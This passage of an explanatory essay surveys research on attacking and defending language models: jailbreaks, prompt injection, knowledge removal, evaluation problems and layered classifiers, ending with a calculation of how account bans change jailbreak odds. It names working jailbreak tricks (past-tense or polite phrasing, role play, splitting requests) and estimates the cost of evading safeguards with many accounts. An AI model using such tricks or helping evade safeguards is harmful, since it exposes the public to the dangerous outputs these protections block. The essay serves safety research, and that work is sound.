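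Language models take much of that advantage away. Carlini asked his audience for a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. An automated attack would also need the function to change smoothly as the model got closer to answering. Researchers use a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". If an attack fails to produce that opening, some other prompt may still get the instructions.

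Salvatore and colleagues, who traced adversarial examples to the huge range of images that networks classify as a cat, share his pessimism about the difficulty. They warn that getting a model to behave well over all possible images and texts "may be even harder" than the problem image researchers failed to solve. They expect a similar weakness in text, where a vast number of gibberish passages would each make a model confident about a given next word. They think this is a likely extension of their work on images but haven't measured it.

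But they draw the opposite practical conclusion. They call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment and hope that someone who solves them will find ideas that carry over. Carlini was speaking to people who might have less than ten years, and who would therefore be unwise to work on another unsolved problem first. Someone who studies how networks perceive the world has no such deadline and could reasonably start with the simplest case where networks still fail.

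A bigger difficulty with Carlini's advice is that developers can't always choose an easier problem. If a company sells a model that answers questions on any subject, and wants it never to help anyone make a weapon, attackers will look for prompts on which it fails. The company can settle for a weaker goal, as Anthropic did when it set out to stop only universal jailbreaks, but then it can't guarantee that the model will never help. The prediction of defeat is also extrapolated from one problem. No theorem rules out a robust image classifier, and people can classify images robustly.

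### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) made the fullest case that researchers are now worse off than they were with images. It examined six areas of research, including prompt injection, attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and models meant to stay safe even if someone retrains them. Jailbreaks show most of the difficulties.

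| | Standard game with images | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker succeeds if | The label changes | Somebody judges the answer harmful |
| The attacker may submit | A given image, changed within a limit | Any text |
| The best attacks come from | Following the gradient | Human experts |
| Defenders can use | Proofs, or training on close to the worst allowed change | Training on known attacks, extra classifiers, random changes to the prompt |
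| Someone repeating the test later has | The same weights and images | A model that the company may have changed |

The size limit made sense for images because a large change to a picture can change the right answer. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog isn't an attack, since the classifier should change its answer. A language model should refuse to explain bomb-making whatever the prompt looks like, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Rando and colleagues list attacks that use role play, strings of gibberish and very long prompts.

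An attacker who has the model's weights can also retrain the model or delete parts of it. This would be pointless against an image classifier, because anyone can make a classifier inaccurate by training it badly. A jailbreaker doesn't mind damaging the model as long as it still gives the harmful answer. At the other extreme, a user can ask a model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed. The output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

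Removing knowledge from a model has also become harder to define. It used to mean making the model behave as if it had never seen a particular training record. Now researchers may want a model to forget everything about biological weapons or Harry Potter, but the relevant facts are scattered across a huge number of documents and overlap with biology or literature that the model should still know.

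When a problem is hard to define, attacks on it tend to be weak, and this holds back defences. Mądry and colleagues could train a network on nearly the worst change to each image because they could use gradients to find it. Rando and colleagues say that automated searches over text are extremely inefficient and close to random search. Developers therefore train models on known attacks, and nobody can quantify how well this protects against unknown ones.

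If researchers use a language model to judge another model's answers, a prompt may fool both models, and the researchers then record a successful attack as a failure. They also have to check that a defence leaves the model useful, since a model can be safe simply by refusing every request. Accuracy on clean images was enough to show this for an image classifier, but no single test is enough for a general-purpose assistant.

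Rando and colleagues also respond to the claim that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image errors by noting that an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent questions. Some researchers hope to find signals inside a model that precede harmful behaviour and suppress them, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues compare this approach to the image detectors of 2017, which new attacks defeated, and cite work that has already bypassed some of the new methods.

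The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted a version of the paper in 2026 under a blunter title, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress" (LLMs are large language models). Rando and colleagues kept the abstract almost word for word, but they changed their February 2025 warning that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress" to say that it "may be failing" to do so. Rando, previously at ETH Zurich, and Carlini, previously at Google DeepMind, now work at Anthropic. The paper cites Anthropic's classifiers as an example of the layered approach it questions.

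The title overstates the paper's argument. Taken literally, it is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that an expert needed far longer to jailbreak one system than an earlier one. It is easier to defend if "progress" means progress towards a worst-case guarantee.

### Choose smaller problems and measure them

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached much the same diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, which appeared in the same month as the first version. They argue that progress on images was slow largely because researchers pursued higher benchmark scores without testing their defences carefully. They fear that language-model researchers will repeat this mistake with worse tools.

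Researchers have lost, among other tools, a check that could have exposed the error-correcting image defence of 2020. They could remove the attacker's limit and, if the defence still appeared to hold, conclude that something was wrong with their test. Attackers of language models already have no limit, and automated attacks still often fail without a lot of human effort, so researchers can no longer draw that conclusion from a failed attack.

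Judging the results is unreliable too. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which language models used as judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Scores that combine several harms are also hard to interpret. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score may then reflect a developer's policy rather than a successful attack.

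Their remedy is to separate the question of how well a model withstands attacks from the question of what it ought to refuse. They suggest four changes:

- Researchers would test one narrow kind of harm at a time, choosing some that a program can recognise easily, such as slurs.
- They would compare attacks by how well they achieve a goal that needs no judge, such as making the model produce a particular harmless reply.
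- They would work mainly on models with public weights. Companies could help by keeping fixed versions of their own models available to researchers for a guaranteed period.
- They would build shared leaderboards, and reviewers would discourage attacks that have no public code.

Their most useful example is a model trained to withhold a key unless the user enters a secret phrase. Attackers look for an input that releases the key. Because the developers chose the phrase, they know that such an input exists, so an attack that doesn't find one has fallen short. Researchers couldn't draw that conclusion when an attack on an image defence failed.

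The planted phrase has to be one that a good attack could plausibly find. If it were ten words picked at random from 100,000, and attackers could not tell from the model when a guess was close, they would have to search $10^{50}$ possibilities. Every method would fail, so researchers could not use the test to compare them. Even a method that finds planted phrases may be poor at finding weaknesses that come from ordinary training.

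Others have given similar advice about narrower topics. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi et al. (2025) found that safeguards for models anyone can download are so hard to test that people can easily overestimate their durability. They recommended limiting claims to constrained, well-defined threat models. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando complains that jailbreaks are turning into a "new ImageNet competition", a contest over scores that adds little understanding. In the full post on ICLR Blogposts, he advises researchers to avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

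Outsiders had broken more than 50 image defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, but Schwinn and colleagues expected less of this checking for language models, because attacks on them need far more computation and labour. The smallest models in the usual benchmarks have over 7 billion weights, about twenty times as many as the record-holding CIFAR-10 network. They thought many researchers would lack the means or the incentive to check other people's defences, so bad ones might survive. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defences. Retesting has therefore not stopped, but their team included members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary university group could do the same.

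They also discuss objections to their own proposal. Simplified problems may become obsolete as models improve, and academics who study public models may rediscover mistakes that companies have already fixed. A more serious worry is that a narrow test can miss attacks that are easy to carry out. Putting a harmful request in the past tense, or asking politely, could jailbreak most leading models. Automated attacks had missed both tricks, which people found by studying real models without simplifying the problem.

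### When a measurable problem has no attacker

The advice to make progress measurable can conflict with the advice to start from a real attacker. The standard image game had most of what Schwinn and colleagues ask for: a simple goal, small public datasets, an attacker whose powers could be written as one formula and, from 2020, a good leaderboard. But Gilmer and colleagues could find no real attacker who played it. Scores on a test based on slurs and planted phrases could likewise rise for years while people get dangerous answers by asking in the past tense.

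Rando and colleagues consider the opposing view that the field's apparent confusion is a sign of maturity. On this view, researchers studied small changes to images because the problem was hard enough to be instructive and because a secure system would have to solve it anyway. Researchers could have set similar limits for text, such as letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. They mostly chose to study attackers who can type anything, which makes the problem messy, as real security problems are.

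Rando and colleagues accept part of this in their own recommendation. They see at least two good reasons to do adversarial research. One is to find weaknesses in real systems, where a vague definition of harm is acceptable if the danger is clear and immediate. The other is to understand the phenomenon, which requires a formal problem that people can study rigorously. They recommend that each paper state its reason and that reviewers judge it accordingly. They add that researchers who can't make progress on carefully limited problems have little hope of making progress on broad ones.

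This would prevent the confusion that Gilmer and colleagues found in image papers, which warned of a security danger and then tested an abstract problem. But it doesn't help a researcher choose which abstract problem to study. Robustness to small image changes was at least necessary for many kinds of security. Whether solving a simplified language problem is also necessary depends on what its designers simplify.

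A simplified test that only limits the attacker's input can still show that a model is insecure. Anyone who can type a whole prompt can also type a twenty-word prefix, so a model that a prefix can jailbreak isn't secure. But researchers still have to decide which answers are harmful. If the test's designers make this easier by substituting a harm that is simpler to recognise, a failure on the test no longer implies a failure on the original harm. A company may protect its model against questions about biological weapons and barely try to stop slurs. The UK institute found such a gap between biological misuse and other harmful requests, so a failure in one area is weak evidence of a failure in another.

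Prompt injection tests can be both realistic and measurable. An attacker who hides instructions in an email often wants a specific action, such as forwarding a document, and a program can check whether the assistant did it. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but note that realistic test environments are expensive to build and that attackers can still write anything. The hidden key also has a real counterpart, since some companies put passwords in their system prompts. Testing whether an attacker can extract one requires no judge or invented motive.

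### Continue with layered safeguards

The case for carrying on rests on a different interpretation of the decade of research on image classifiers. Researchers usually tested a classifier by itself, against an attacker who had its weights and unlimited time. Few products are exposed in that way, so on this view a field can fail the test and still produce useful protection. Companies that surround their models with filters have acted on this view, and Rando and colleagues treat it as a serious alternative to their own.

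Defenders can also use a second model to check the meaning of a language model's answer, as Schwinn and colleagues point out. Image researchers lacked this option because a classifier's output was only a label, and the label "guacamole" looks the same whether or not someone has tampered with the picture. The early image detectors looked instead for tiny changes in the input, which attackers learned to hide. A second model can recognise instructions for making a nerve agent even if the prompt that produced them was a poem. An attacker then has to get the answer past this check too, and disguising the answer risks making it less useful to the attacker.

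Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have clearly protected users. But they worry that as companies add components and keep the details secret, outsiders find it harder to attack each part properly or to tell why an attack failed. If a model resists last year's attack, its developers may have fixed the underlying weakness or only added a filter for that attack. Rando and colleagues say that in other areas of security, preventing researchers from examining a system has led to severe breaches.

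Layered defences don't have to be secret, though. Anthropic published the design of its classifiers and paid outsiders to attack them. That answers part of the objection, but those outsiders attacked the system through prompts and couldn't inspect its weights the way Athalye and colleagues had inspected the image defences.

The other reply is about how often a defence may fail. Rando and colleagues think that a rare successful attack matters more as models become more capable. How much it matters also depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails, which a success rate doesn't measure.

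### What the threat of a ban changes

Suppose that each attempt to jailbreak a model has a 0.1% chance of working, whatever happened on earlier attempts. If attempts are free, someone who makes 5,000 of them succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts therefore hardly slows a patient attacker.

Now suppose that every failed attempt carries a 10% chance that the company closes the account. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt works and $b$ the chance of a ban after a failure. An attacker either succeeds at once or fails, avoids a ban and is back where they started, so the account's overall chance of success $S$ satisfies

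$$S = p + (1-p)(1-b)\,S, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad S=\frac{p}{p+b(1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.001$ and $b=0.1$, this comes to about 1%. The model is as easy to fool as before, but the typical attacker gets only about ten attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues have this kind of protection in mind when they count getting caught as one of the downsides for an attacker, and a benchmark of the model alone would not measure it.

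An attacker can open more accounts. At these rates, one success takes about 100 accounts on average, and 301 accounts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If each account costs $20 to set up, a success costs about $2,000 on average. That should discourage someone who wants a chatbot to write spam or reveal its codename, since either is worth much less, but it wouldn't stop a government or a criminal group that expects to steal millions.

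Bans also affect innocent customers. Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If a tenth of those refusals led to a ban, and they were spread evenly, a customer who sent 1,000 messages would have a 5% chance of losing the account. A company would probably have to ban people less readily or review cases by hand. If each failure carried a 1% chance of a ban, an attacker's chance of success per account would rise to about 9%.

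Assuming that attempts are independent favours the defender in one respect, because attackers learn from refusals and their later attempts may be better than their first. They may also be able to practise where nobody can ban them. Schwinn and colleagues recall that in 2023 researchers developed attacks on public models that also worked on the largest commercial ones, although companies later updated some of the commercial models to resist them. If an attacker already has a prompt that works half the time, a 10% risk of a ban makes almost no difference.

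In prompt injection, the attacker may have no account to ban. The attacker hides instructions on a web page, and other people's assistants read them. If 5,000 assistants visit the page and each has a 0.1% chance of following the instructions, an average of five people will become victims, and banning their accounts would punish the wrong people. Limiting what an assistant can do after an injection succeeds, as CaMeL does, helps more.

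Whether a 1% chance per account is low enough depends on how much harm one success can do and whether others can repeat it. A company can tolerate an occasional offensive reply, and a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment. If 1,000 people each use one account to seek instructions for a biological weapon, about ten will get past the safeguards at that rate, and any of the ten can publish the prompt.
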